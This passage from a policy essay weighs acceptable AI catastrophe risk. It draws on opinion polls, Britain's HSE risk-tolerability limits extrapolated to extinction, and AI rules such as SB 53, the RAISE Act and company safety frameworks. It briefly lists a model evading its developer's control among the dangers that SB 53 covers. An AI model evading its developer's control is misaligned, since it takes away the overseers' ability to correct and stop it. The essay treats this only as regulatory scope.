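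The American results show clearly that people want AI development to be slower, but provide little evidence of how much they would give up for that. People may think AI is moving too quickly because they worry about jobs or data centres, and the question doesn't include anything they might lose if it slowed down. The Fox News question does include a disadvantage of going slowly, and most voters still preferred care.

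The Australian questions are more useful because they quantify both sides of the trade-off. The ten-year delay is worse than launching by Bostrom's simplest measure. If the catastrophe is extinction, launching at a 5% risk gives people alive today an average of 1,330 years of life, while waiting ten years for a 0.5% risk gives them about 1,094. Counting deaths also favours launching, because the delay prevents 360 million expected deaths from AI while about 620 million people die of other causes. Four in five Australians would still wait, and Noetel reports majority support even for delays of 50 years. Respondents may not have believed that AI would save so many lives, and they weren't asked to assume it.

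The last question gives some support to Häggström's guess that most people would refuse a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a much longer life. But the survey offered only 20 extra years, and half of the respondents didn't refuse, so neither side had a solid majority at that level of risk. The survey also covered only two rich countries, so it doesn't represent world opinion.

There is also little sign of the elections Häggström wants. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A candidate could therefore win an election without ever mentioning the risk, and the result would be almost no evidence of whether voters had agreed to the risk.

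### How safety regulators set limits

In the same Australian survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is less true of drugs than of planes and reactors, because a patient with a fatal disease might gladly take a drug that had a one-in-ten chance of killing them. Regulators limit the risk from reactors because the people living nearby, unlike such a patient, can't choose the risk for themselves and have little to gain from it.

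The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it sets such limits in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It divides risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules out these risks whatever the benefits, unless someone can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to continue. For a member of the public, the region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. For workers, it begins at 1 in 1,000.
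- **Tolerable.** People put up with these risks for the sake of the benefits, as long as whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** Below about one in a million a year, HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions.

Benefits therefore count in the middle region but generally not in the top one. HSE sets the upper limit because it holds that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. It adds that weighing costs against benefits does not by itself set a limit, and that society finds some risks unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". It also warns that fixed limits may lead regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

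HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It took this figure from the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. The limit therefore comes from a political decision about one place rather than from a formula.

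In practice, the limit for large accidents is less strict than it sounds. An estimated 50 or so of about 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because of the number of people an accident might kill. HSE instead asks companies to take reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expects larger improvements when old plants reach the end of their working lives.

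### From 50 deaths to eight billion

HSE doesn't apply its criterion to human extinction. My extrapolation to extinction assumes that the highest tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times 50 deaths, so the limit falls from 1 in 5,000 a year to about 1 in 800 billion a year.

Nobody could ever show that an AGI met this limit, since the universe is only about 14 billion years old. The limit is also 800 million times lower than the 0.1% background risk of extinction used in earlier examples, so it would forbid an AGI that removed nearly all of that risk and added a tiny risk of its own. The assumption of proportionality is arbitrary. If ten times as many deaths required a frequency a hundred times lower, the limit would be about 1 in 130 billion billion. HSE warns that the original criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam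 or a crush in a sports stadium. I don't think the extrapolated figure is a meaningful standard for AGI.

The limit on risk to an individual is more informative because it needs no extrapolation. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.75% over 75 years. The concerned experts' 20% estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, if we treat it as a risk of death, is about 27 times that. The sceptics' 0.12% is within the limit but still about 16 times higher than HSE's broadly acceptable level, so even by their estimate a developer would have to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

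This test ignores whether a risk kills people one at a time or all together. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should want a stricter limit. There is also a reason to want a looser one. The benefits HSE has in mind include jobs, cheaper production, convenience, and supplies of electricity and water. It is reasonable to say that none of these could justify a high risk of death, but harder to say so about a technology that might save the lives of the people it endangers, who already face an average risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year by HSE's figures.

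### Severity in AI rules

AI laws also set a level of severity, but without a maximum frequency. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

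SB 53's main duties apply based on the developer's size rather than the severity of the risk. They cover companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Severity determines what these companies must disclose, since they have to report critical safety incidents and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

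The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally went further. It prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and courts could have considered both probability and benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, including its threshold of 50.

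| Rules | Severity | What the developer must do | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Much the same | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no number | Set its own risk levels and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | The developer decides |
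| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Add safeguards once a model reaches set levels of capability | None |

The European code comes closest to HSE's approach, because developers who sign it must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm and then justify accepting the risk. But each developer chooses its own limit, as if the owner of a chemical plant could decide how many deaths among its neighbours were acceptable. None of the four requires a developer to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

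Company frameworks mostly set risk limits in terms of capabilities rather than probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon's framework a score of 8% for how well it defines the risk the company will tolerate. The framework identifies a dangerous capability, such as enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and use a biological weapon, but gives no probability of a disaster. The evaluation recommends that Amazon state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

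A capability is much easier to test for than the probability of a catastrophe, which is a good reason to use it as a trigger for safeguards. But such a trigger doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 puts a risk of killing 51 people in the same category as a risk of killing everyone, and doesn't require more caution for the second.

A numerical limit would fill this gap only if somebody could show whether a system met it. Engineers can use the records of valves, tanks and earlier plants to estimate how often a chemical plant will fail. Nobody has such records for AGI, so the effect of a 1% limit would depend mostly on who had the burden of proof. Häggström would require developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. Under that rule, a 1% limit would prohibit AGI until safety research could support such a claim. If regulators instead had to prove that the risk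 was above 1%, the same limit might never stop a release.
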